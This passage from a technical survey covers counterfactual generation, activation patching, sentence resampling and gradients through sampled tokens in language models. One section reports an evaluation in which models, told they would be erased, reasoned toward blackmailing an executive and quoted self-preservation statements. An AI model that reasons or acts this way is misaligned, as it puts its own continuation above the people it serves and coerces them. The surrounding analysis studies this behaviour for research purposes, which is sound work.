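The same method can separate an intervention's direct effect on later words from its effect through the words in between. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 to invent census records, with each person's sex listed before their marital status, occupation and income. They changed the sex and regenerated everything after it, which gives the total effect on income. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex but kept the other attributes, and regenerated only from the income onwards.

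Changing the sex in a record to female left the income the same or lowered it for most men, and changing it to male left the income the same or raised it for most women. Total effects varied more than direct effects. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would have missed the pattern. The evidence is weaker than the 114 usable records suggest, because the model wrote them in only three lists and people in the same list share a context.

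### Recovering the noise behind a finished text

Often the researcher has only a text and no record of the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues use hindsight sampling to draw noise that could have produced it:

1. Run the original model over the text, and record the logits at each position.
2. Draw a winning sum for the token that appears there, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$. The largest sum follows this distribution whichever token wins.
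3. For every other token, draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, and allow only values below the winning sum.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum to get its noise.
5. Run the altered model from the same prompt and add the recovered noise to its logits at each position. If the new text outlasts the original, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the text contains A. The procedure might draw sums of −0.311 for A and −0.416 for B. Subtracting the log probabilities gives noise of 0.2 and 0.5, the values used earlier, and B replaces A when A's probability falls to 0.5. But the procedure could also recover noise of 1.0 and −0.3, in which case A would still be chosen. One text therefore has many possible counterfactuals, and the researcher should draw the noise several times before saying how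 that text would have changed.

If the original model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the altered model gives A and B equal probability, an original A stays A in 83% of draws (0.5 divided by 0.6), and an original B always stays B. Averaged over the original model's choices, A appears 0.6 × 0.83 = 50% of the time, which matches the altered model. This match is guaranteed only for texts that the original model sampled. If the researcher feeds in human writing, the average may not match what the altered model would write.

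Replaying the recovered noise in the unaltered model should reproduce the original text word for word. This tests the code and means the comparison starts from zero difference.

#### Side effects of editing and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling to look for side effects of interventions on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They gave each original model the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, sampled 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens, and generated a counterfactual for each from the altered model. These prompts had little to do with the interventions, so a precise intervention should have left most of the text unchanged.

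The MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL, which made the model place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand, were the most precise, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15% between the original and counterfactual text. The text changed more under the other interventions, which included steering LLaMA3 towards honesty, steering both models from male towards female biographies, and replacing LLaMA3 with its instruction-tuned version.

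The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs of Wikipedia continuations for each altered model. For each MEMIT edit, four of the five texts are identical to the originals, while none from the steered or instruction-tuned models are. Five pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern suggests that the 10–15% for MEMIT mostly reflects a few texts that changed a lot. In one of these, the koala edit changed where a moth is said to live from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy, so editing one animal's habitat seems to have affected another's.

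Edit distance is a poor measure of a side effect's size, however, because small differences in word choice accumulate quickly, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. The result for instruction tuning is also less worrying than the others, since developers use instruction tuning to change a model's behaviour broadly.

A second test used 75 sentences from the original GPT2-XL that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the Louvre in Rome, and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. These figures probably understate the edit's effect, because three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris" and recovered noise favours the words of the original text.

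The edit changed the founder and the date as well as the city. In the original model's text, the Louvre "was established in the city of Paris in 1308" by a Bernard le Gendre. In the counterfactual text, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edit may have had side effects, or that the model may associate each city with different continuations.

Researchers could test whether the word "Rome" alone explains the change in the later words by giving the unaltered model that word and replaying the same noise. If the unaltered model also wrote about the Pope, the new word was enough. If it didn't, the edit must have affected the later words in some other way.

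### Recovered noise as a control on similarity

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recover noise from a student's text, change the target grade in the prompt, and replay the noise so that the new version stays close to the student's own. They multiply the noise by a parameter $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the model decodes greedily, and at higher values it keeps more of the original.

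They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 rewrites of school summaries and 1,200 rewrites of essays by university students learning English. Similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance. Validity measures how well the grade of the new text, as judged by another language model, agrees with the target grade, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Comparing each version of the model with and without replayed noise isolates what the noise contributes:

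| Training | Noise | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not replayed | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| None | Replayed | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| On student writing | Not replayed | 0.382 | 0.151 | 0.290 | 0.102 |
| On student writing | Replayed | 0.795 | −0.026 | 0.733 | −0.005 |
| On student writing and grade preferences | Not replayed | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
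| On student writing and grade preferences | Replayed | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay made the texts more similar to the originals in every comparison. But in the model trained only on student writing, it kept so much of the original that the target grade no longer had any effect. Training on grade preferences restored the effect, and replay then reduced validity only slightly on the summaries but by a third on the essays. Four teachers also compared replayed rewrites of summaries with rewrites from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. They judged the replayed version more similar to the original in 62% of the cases where they saw a difference, but no more useful overall.

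These results are evidence that noise can carry information about a text from one run to another, but they are weaker evidence of what any student would have written. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that students plan and revise, whereas their causal model produces one token at a time.

The method also differs from hindsight sampling in two ways. First, it recovers noise that reproduces the text but doesn't draw that noise with the right frequencies. For example, if A was the model's top choice, the procedure always gives A positive noise, although A could also have won with noise of −0.1 if B's was −0.5. Second, $\beta$ was only 0.1 or 0.05 in the main tests, so replaying the weakened noise in the unaltered model may not reproduce the original text. Both differences are acceptable in a writing tool, but a researcher measuring an intervention's effect should use exact hindsight sampling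 with the noise at full strength.

### When the two texts differ in length

The methods described so far assign a noise value to each vocabulary token at each numbered position. Suppose the original text is "The museum is in Rome today" and the altered model generates "The museum is located in Rome today". The noise that helped select "Rome" in the original belongs to position 5, where the altered model generates "in". When the altered model generates "Rome" at position 6, it uses the noise that helped select "today" in the original.

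After one extra word, the noise no longer applies to the same choices. If the altered text reaches the same idea a sentence later, the two choices are connected only by the words the model has written. Noise that strongly favours "Rome" at position 5 may even insert the word where it makes little sense. Hindsight sampling also has no recovered noise to replay past the end of the original text.

Averages over many pairs are still correct, because each run is still a proper sample from its model. But the pairing cancels less of the random variation, and the later parts of two texts may be barely more similar than those of independent runs. Researchers who compare individual texts could report where each pair first diverges as well as the overall edit distance. The words and the noise match up to that point, so the first different token is the clearest sign of the intervention. Later differences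 combine the effects of the intervention, the new words and noise that may no longer line up.

### Many noise models fit the same probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each token but doesn't specify how to draw one at random. The Gumbel-max trick is one way to do it. Oberst and Sontag point out that data alone can't distinguish this trick from any other mechanism that gives the same probabilities, even if the data include samples from the altered model. But these mechanisms can give different answers about what a particular text would have been under the intervention.

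Inverse transform sampling shows the problem. It lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token on whose stretch a random number falls. Suppose the random number is 0.65:

| | A | B | C | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | B, which covers 0.40 to 0.70 |
| After the intervention | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | C, which covers 0.62 to 1.00 |

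The token changed from B to C even though the intervention raised B's probability by a larger factor than C's. If the list had started with B, any random number that originally picked B would still pick B after the intervention. The counterfactual therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary.

Oberst and Sontag's answer is a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p$ be the probabilities before the change and $p'$ those after it. If the original token is $i$, another token $j$ may not replace it when

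$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

Counterfactual stability means that a token can replace the original only if its probability grew by a larger factor than the original's. The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this condition because, with the noise held fixed, a new token can win only by gaining on the original. Chatzi and colleagues found that Gumbel-max kept texts closest to the original, followed by inverse transform sampling and then fresh noise. Stability should keep texts closer to the original, but closeness isn't evidence that a counterfactual is correct.

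Stability is also an assumption, and *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes it as an axiom imposed on counterfactuals. Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies it. Chatzi and colleagues report an argument by Haugh and Singal (2023) that stability needs a justification specific to each application and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a different defence. If the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum, and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. This approach goes back to a 1927 model of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and they acknowledge that they are appealing to precedent. The result rules out other kinds of noise for samplers of this kind, but it doesn't show that a language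 model has to sample this way.

Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, train the mechanism to reduce the variance of the estimated effect. They report lower variance than with fixed mechanisms, including on questions not used in training. This makes sense when the researcher wants an average, because every valid mechanism gives the same average in the long run, and one with lower variance needs fewer samples to estimate it accurately.

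The objection is less serious when a researcher generates both texts with Gumbel noise, because the mechanism is then known and the replayed text is what the same program would have written with the altered model. If a text came from an unknown sampler or a person, the researcher has to guess the mechanism. Claims about how such a text would have changed are more convincing if they also hold under another reasonable noise model.

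### Comparing actions by their meaning

Even when the sampling mechanism is known, replaying its noise can preserve the token an agent chose without preserving what the choice meant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In a counterfactual scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 now means facing it. Replaying the noise makes the token "2" more likely again, and so makes the reckless choice more likely, although the agent had been cautious. If the new scene has more options than the old one, the noise for the extra options is undefined.

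Their alternative puts the shared noise on a description of the action, such as cautious or courageous. The method records the description of the original action and infers the noise behind it. It uses that noise to find how the agent would behave in the new scene, then picks an action that fits. If $y'$ is the new description, $s'$ the new scene and $a'$ a possible action, the last step uses

$$P(a' \mid y', s') \propto P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')$$

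An action becomes likely if it matches the description and the model would often choose it in the new scene. The method needs only samples from the language model, so it works without access to the logits, but it takes many samples.

Pona and colleagues repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, using the person's profession as the description. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level noise. In a test on Reddit comments, they replaced the last word of each prompt and tracked the emotion of the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with token-level noise. For a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%.

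The method is designed to preserve the description, so a low rate of change shows that it works as intended, not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals also average out to the altered model's own behaviour, so the method is one more mechanism that fits the same probabilities. The choice between it and token-level noise depends on what the researcher wants to hold constant. Carrying over the caution makes sense when predicting what a cautious agent would do in a new scene. But a method that tries to keep the profession the same is unsuitable for testing whether gender steering also changes people's professions.

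## When does a change persist, grow or get corrected?

After a single change, a model's later text may soon show no sign of it, take a new direction for a while and then return to the old one, or end in a different answer. To find out which, researchers change a state or a sentence once, let the model continue generating, and compare the outcome with unaltered runs.

### Patching between correct and wrong answers

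A model that samples its words can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this variation to test how easily patching one state turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinations (fluent false statements). For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with the correct "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon".

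The patching experiment used eight of these prompts. Akarlar took a correct run, replaced its hidden state at one layer, one step after the prompt, with the state from a wrong run of the same prompt, and let the model continue by itself. The reverse patch put a state from a correct run into a wrong one. Each layer and direction had 24 trials. States from wrong runs led to wrong answers in up to 87.5% of trials (layer 20), while states from correct runs led to correct answers in at most 33.3% (layer 24). The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that a run enters easily and rarely leaves.

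The controls can't support this asymmetry, because they cover only one direction, the attempt to correct a wrong run:

| Patch applied to a wrong run | Trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| State from a correct run of the same prompt | 24 | 33.3% |
| State from a correct run of a different prompt | 48 | 12.5% |
| State from another wrong run of the same prompt | 24 | 12.5% |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 48 | 10.4% |

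The 87.5% should be compared with how often these prompts lead to a wrong answer without a patch. Only 10.4% of unpatched runs were correct, so up to 89.6% may have been wrong (some answers were neither). The larger set of samples, covering all 27 prompts, gives a lower baseline. Akarlar's counts there come to 55% wrong and 32% correct without a patch. If the eight prompts were typical, the average corruption rate of 68.5% was only moderately above the 55% baseline, and the best correction rate was about the same as the 32% of answers that were correct without a patch.

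The results would show the same asymmetry without any basin if a patch merely disrupted the run, so that the model in effect generated its answer again. On these prompts the new answer would usually be wrong, whichever direction the researcher patched in. The missing control is to patch a state from one correct run into another, and a state from a different prompt into a correct run, and count the wrong answers.

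The evidence for correction is also weak. The 33.3% is the best result from 28 layers, with a p-value of 0.025 against no patch and 0.056 against a patch from a different prompt, and neither p-value is corrected for the search over layers. Akarlar also reports that correction needs a sustained intervention, because patching layer 20 for four steps instead of one raised the rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But the same single-step patch gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% in three parts of the study, a spread almost as large as the claimed benefit of patching for longer. More trials would help, as would using the same sampling noise in patched and unpatched runs.

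### Patching a state from written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched states from such reasoning into runs prompted for the answer alone, then studied the text that followed.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The model solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% without. For each problem, they took the hidden state at one token of the reasoning and put it at the last position of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer. The model then wrote up to 400 tokens with greedy decoding. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and every other layer.

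For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, including 205 of the 211 problems that the original reasoning got wrong. But there are about 2,400 patches to try for reasoning of 150 tokens, and their average success rate was only 18% to 33%, depending on the layer.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. So the content of the state usually matters, but a random disturbance is sometimes enough. The 99.5% figure needs a separate baseline, obtained by trying equally many random vectors on each problem and counting the problems that at least one of them solves.

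The text after the patch suggests how the successful patches work. These are the results for states from the first and last quarters of the reasoning, leaving out texts that gave no answer:

| Text after the patch | Share, first quarter | Share, last quarter | Correct, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations with little prose | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
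| One short step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the model gave a number without writing out steps, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch. For states from the first quarter, roughly nine in ten successes included some written working. So the patch usually worked by making the model write out steps, despite the instruction not to, and those steps led to the answer through the token path.

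One example weakens the idea that the solution was already in the patched state. On a problem about how many grams of a 300-gram bag of chips a person can eat within a calorie limit, the model's original reasoning gave 240. After a patch from the word "each", the model worked through the problem again and reached the correct answer, 48. The state may have held something about the solution, or it may only have prompted a second attempt. Sampling fresh reasoning for the 211 failed problems would show how often a second attempt succeeds without a patch.

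### Resampling everything after a sentence

Researchers can also change the text itself, which needs no access to the model's internals. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this to find out which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each question, they used one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, which averaged 144 sentences in length.

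For each sentence $S_i$, they kept the text before it and had the model write 100 continuations, each starting with a replacement sentence $T_i$. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept $S_i$. The comparison measures a total effect because the model rewrites everything after the sentence.

However, the replacement often repeats the original in other words. Suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of runs that keep $S_i$. Of the 100 replacements, 80 mean the same as $S_i$ and also lead to "19" 90% of the time, while the other 20 say something else and lead to "19" only 30% of the time. Over all 100 runs, the rate is 78%, and the sentence looks unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only replacements with a different meaning:

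$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means the two sentences differ in meaning. In the example, the KL divergence rises from 0.06 with all replacements to 1.03 with the filter.

The filter leaves only 20 runs in the example, so the 30% has a standard error of ten percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ. They judge meaning with a small language model that turns sentences into vectors, and count two sentences as different when their cosine similarity is below 0.8. Such a model may give similar vectors to "the answer is 19 bits" and "the answer is 20 bits", even though the two are opposites for this purpose.

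Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method gave the opposite ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, so it doesn't measure how a plan affects the answer through calculations the model hasn't yet done.

One question was how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Five hexadecimal digits at four bits each would give 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), so the answer is 19. The model first worked toward 20, and the accuracy of resampled continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and accuracy jumped. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence.

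Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by keeping the text fixed and blocking later tokens from attending to one sentence. The two methods agreed only weakly on which sentences affect which, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This difference would make sense if distant effects depend largely on the sentences in between, although sampling noise also lowers both figures.

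### When a removed sentence comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't keep its content out of the text, because the model may write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, define a sentence's resilience as the number of times they have to remove its content before it stays away:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model write a new continuation from that point.
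2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the score, move to that sentence, and start again from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the continuation is close enough, or after a set number of rounds.

They then measure a sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\; T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

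Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant reads that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

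The way the measure works partly guarantees the result for plans. A run kept free of any plan to blackmail the executive is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so the absence of the plan may be a sign of a different decision as well as its cause. The same bias would make statements of self-preservation look more important than they are, which makes their very low score more convincing. But the score covers only sentences, and Macar and colleagues caution that the models' internal states may represent self-preservation even when the text doesn't mention it.

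### Inserted sentences and the model's own

Earlier researchers often tested a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they had written. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model produced at the same point. They wanted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They either inserted one from elsewhere or sampled many continuations at that point and chose one with the intended meaning.

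Inserted sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail, whether the researchers wrote them or took them from other models or from other runs of the same model. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and some of them eliminated blackmail altogether. But the text immediately around the sentence gave a different impression:

| Source of the sentence | No effect nearby | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
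|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Sampled at this point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

All four kinds of sentence changed the plan in the nearby text about equally often. But the inserted sentences barely changed the final decision, so the model probably returned to its earlier plan in many runs.

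A transformer computes its state from the text alone, so a handwritten sentence would have exactly the same effect as a sampled one with the same wording. The advantage of the sampled sentences must therefore come from their wording, perhaps because they refer to the situation more specifically. A handwritten sentence like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything, and a model can easily continue as before. Researchers could test this explanation by writing sentences that fit the context as closely as the sampled ones do.

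### Recovering from bad text

If exposure bias is serious, a model's errors should accumulate as it writes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on a transformer trained on Wikipedia. They had it continue article openings written either by people or by the model, and scored the continuations by how much their phrases overlapped with those in real articles. Human-written openings gave almost no advantage, and the ratio of the two scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the openings grew from 20 to 60 words.

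Openings with their words in random order did more harm, with ratios from 1.06 to 1.10. When He and colleagues left a gap between the shuffled words and the text they scored, the model recovered in general quality, though the content may still have changed. Given a real opening about the air force officer Frank Headlam, the model continued with a plausible account of his promotion. After an opening it had written itself, the continuation was also fluent but told a different life story, in which Headlam became chief flying instructor at "Moth City".

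*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) looks at recovery of content while the intervention is still running, which is harder than recovery after it stops. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and mathematical topics while they steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept. In one run, the model was explaining probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation.

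The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered runs, and in 3.8% of all steered runs it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. None of 7,892 unsteered runs contained a restart. In the four smaller models tested, fewer than 1% of runs restarted and improved. About half of the large model's restarts led to a better score, which could happen by chance if later attempts were on average no better than first ones. These rates also exclude runs in which the model returned to the topic without announcing it.

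To separate the effect of steering from that of the text it had produced, McKenzie and colleagues then gave the off-topic text to an unsteered model. The model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of runs and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering on, it tried in 2% to 3% of runs and succeeded in about 50% of those. The off-topic text alone can evidently trigger a correction, and steering makes one less likely.

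They also tested whether the model stays on topic after a correction only because it is now reading on-topic text. They gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length and let it continue. This improved the score over a run without the passage, but text that followed a natural correction improved it 2.1 times as much. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the recovery. Some of the rest may be due to selection, since natural corrections come only from runs where the model managed to correct itself.

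Zeroing 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, so these features contribute to the behaviour but don't account for most of it. A model can also restart without recovering. When McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but was no more likely to improve.

### Does an effect grow as the text goes on?

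An intervention's average effect on the final answer can't grow or fade during generation. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a run ends in a certain answer, given its first $k$ sentences. Before the model has written anything, every altered run has the same probability, say 0.7, compared with 0.5 for unaltered runs. In each run, the probability then moves up or down with every sentence until it reaches 0 or 1. But its average over all altered runs stays the same:

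$$\mathbb{E}[p_k] = p_0 = 0.7$$

The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities over all the ways the text could continue, so the intervention's effect on the answer stays at 0.2 throughout. As the text gets longer, individual runs settle on an answer. A researcher who follows only the runs that ended one way can mistake this for a growing effect.

Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. For each of 40 questions, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the same model the question without the hint, followed by the first $i$ sentences of that reasoning, and sampled 100 answers. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual.

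The experiment removes the hint and keeps only the reasoning the model wrote with it, so any remaining influence must come from that text. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many steps a little and that these biases accumulate. But they chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so supplying more of it would probably raise the rate of that answer even without a hint. Reasoning from unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would be a good control. Their count of the word "Wait" avoids this problem because it covers all the reasoning they collected. The word appeared 30% less often with a hint, which suggests that hinted models reconsidered less.

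### Telling the outcomes apart

Features of the text can return to normal after an intervention, unlike the average effect on the final answer. For example, a steered sentence might be about weddings, while the tenth sentence after it is no more likely to mention them than in an unaltered run. A researcher can also measure how soon individual runs settle on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues treat an answer as settled once more than 98% of resampled continuations give it.

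| What happens to the change | Text soon afterwards | Text further on | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fades | Differs from unaltered runs | Becomes like that of unaltered runs | Same mix as before |
| It fixes the outcome | Almost every continuation leads to one answer | May vary in wording but not in its conclusion | A different mix |
| The model undoes it | Lacks the removed content, or follows the new direction | Restates the removed content or retracts the change | Mostly as before |

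Final answers alone may not show whether a change faded or the model undid it. This matters when a researcher wants to know whether a thought was necessary. If deleting a plan once has no effect because the model writes it again two sentences later, the plan may still be essential. The researcher can test this by searching the later text for the deleted content and removing it again.

The test for a fixed outcome also needs unaltered runs for comparison. Runs settle on an answer even without intervention, so a patched run that settles on a wrong answer might have done so anyway, as many of Akarlar's probably would have.

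### How long to let the model write

The length of the rollouts can reverse a result. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens after a patch, states from the last quarter of the reasoning solved the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. With longer limits, the best single combination from the first quarter solved 71% or 80% of the problems, depending on the limit, while no combination from a later quarter solved more than 24%. The early states led the model to write out its working, which a short limit cuts off before the answer.

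Short rollouts can also make removed content look permanently removed. If the model has a 5% chance of restating a deleted idea in each new sentence, the idea will have returned in 40% of runs after ten sentences and 92% after fifty. Similarly, an off-topic run counts as a steering success if it is cut off just before the model writes "Wait, I made a mistake!"

In a longer rollout, a change may clearly affect the next two sentences but not the final answer, so a study that scores only the answer will miss it. Any token limit also leaves some runs unfinished, and an intervention that makes a model write more will leave more of them unfinished. Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 attention heads in their reasoning model, allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and calculated accuracy with and without the unfinished runs. When they counted unfinished runs as wrong, accuracy was 28% after disabling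 the heads that focus most on particular sentences and 37% after disabling other heads in the same layers. When they excluded those runs, the figures were 29% and 39%, so the unfinished runs hadn't caused the difference.

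## How can gradients pass through generated tokens?

Patching and resampling test interventions that a researcher has already chosen. To search for a better one, the researcher needs to know how to change each number in the intervention, and a gradient gives this for thousands of numbers at once. Nwadike and colleagues optimised their steering vectors on fixed calculations, but training a vector on calculations that the steered model generates requires the gradient to pass through the model's choice of tokens.

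The same problem arises when researchers learn which part of an activation to patch. In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix, copy some of the rotated dimensions from the source into the base, and undo the rotation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what a hypothesis about its inner workings predicts. The loss is usually computed close to the patch. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) trains a single direction on the model's prediction at one point in a sentence, for instance whether a period follows, so no generated token comes between the patch and the loss.

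A subspace can also be tested on the text the model then generates. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports patches meant to swap the carry entering one column of a four-digit calculation, which should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two versions of a model, the patches produced the correct counterfactual answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. The rates were also low on the tuning problems, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting can't be the main reason. Perhaps no subspace at the patched location holds the carry, in which case a gradient through the generated text wouldn't have helped.

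Researchers also use gradients for attribution. They estimate the effect of patching in a different activation by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every activation in the run. If the output comes fifty tokens later, the estimate leaves out any effect through the tokens in between unless the gradient can pass through them.

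Teacher forcing is enough when the target is one exact text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) defines a steering vector for a sequence as one that makes the model generate exactly that sequence under greedy decoding. A researcher can find such a vector by raising the probability of each token given the correct earlier tokens. The problem is harder when many different texts would meet the goal, as with a vector meant to make a story end happily.

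### Where the gradient stops

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If an intervention $v$ affects a loss $L$ through one generated token, written as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all others, the product is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \ell}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits. The middle factor is zero almost everywhere. In the textbook example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3, so raising "the" by 0.01 leaves the choice exactly as it was. At a tie the choice jumps, and there is no derivative at all.

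Sampling with the Gumbel-max trick has the same problem, because with the noise held fixed, a tiny change in the logits almost never changes the token. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sampling method for autoregressive models.

A program may still return a gradient without raising a warning. If a researcher lets the steered model generate text and then backpropagates through the finished text, the program treats the tokens as constants and returns only the gradient through the state path. In the scalar recurrence with feedback, the equivalent mistake gives a derivative of 0.478 after seven steps instead of the true value of 1.41.

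The product rule shows what is missing. Let $P_v(y)$ be the probability that the steered model writes $y$, and $f_v(y)$ the probability of some outcome after that text. Then

$$\nabla_v \sum_y P_v(y)\,f_v(y) = \sum_y P_v(y)\,\nabla_v f_v(y) + \sum_y f_v(y)\,\nabla_v P_v(y)$$

The first sum averages the effects on fixed texts, and ordinary backpropagation estimates it correctly. The second comes from the change in which text the model writes, and every method below estimates it.

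### Soft tokens

One solution is to replace the choice with an average. A soft token weights the embedding of every word in the vocabulary by its probability:

$$\bar e = \sum_w p_w\, e_w$$

In the textbook example, the next input would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times "the", 0.15 times "your" and 0.08 times "that". The average changes smoothly with the logits, and its derivative is simple:

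$$\frac{\partial \bar e}{\partial \ell_j} = p_j\,(e_j - \bar e)$$

Raising a word's logit moves the input towards that word's embedding, and moves it further if the word was already likely. The feedback term in the recurrent Jacobian therefore has a usable value, which it lacks with ordinary text.

Some methods use soft tokens without passing gradients through them. Fahes and colleagues compute soft tokens in one parallel pass over the correct text, then apply a stop-gradient, which makes backpropagation treat them as constants. They train on a blend of these fixed vectors and the true embeddings. Anyone who reuses such code to train an intervention has to remove the stop-gradient so that gradients can pass through the tokens.

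The average also combines possible words instead of selecting one. If a model would begin half its answers with "yes" and half with "no", the soft token is a mixture of the two that appears in neither kind of answer.

### Gumbel-Softmax

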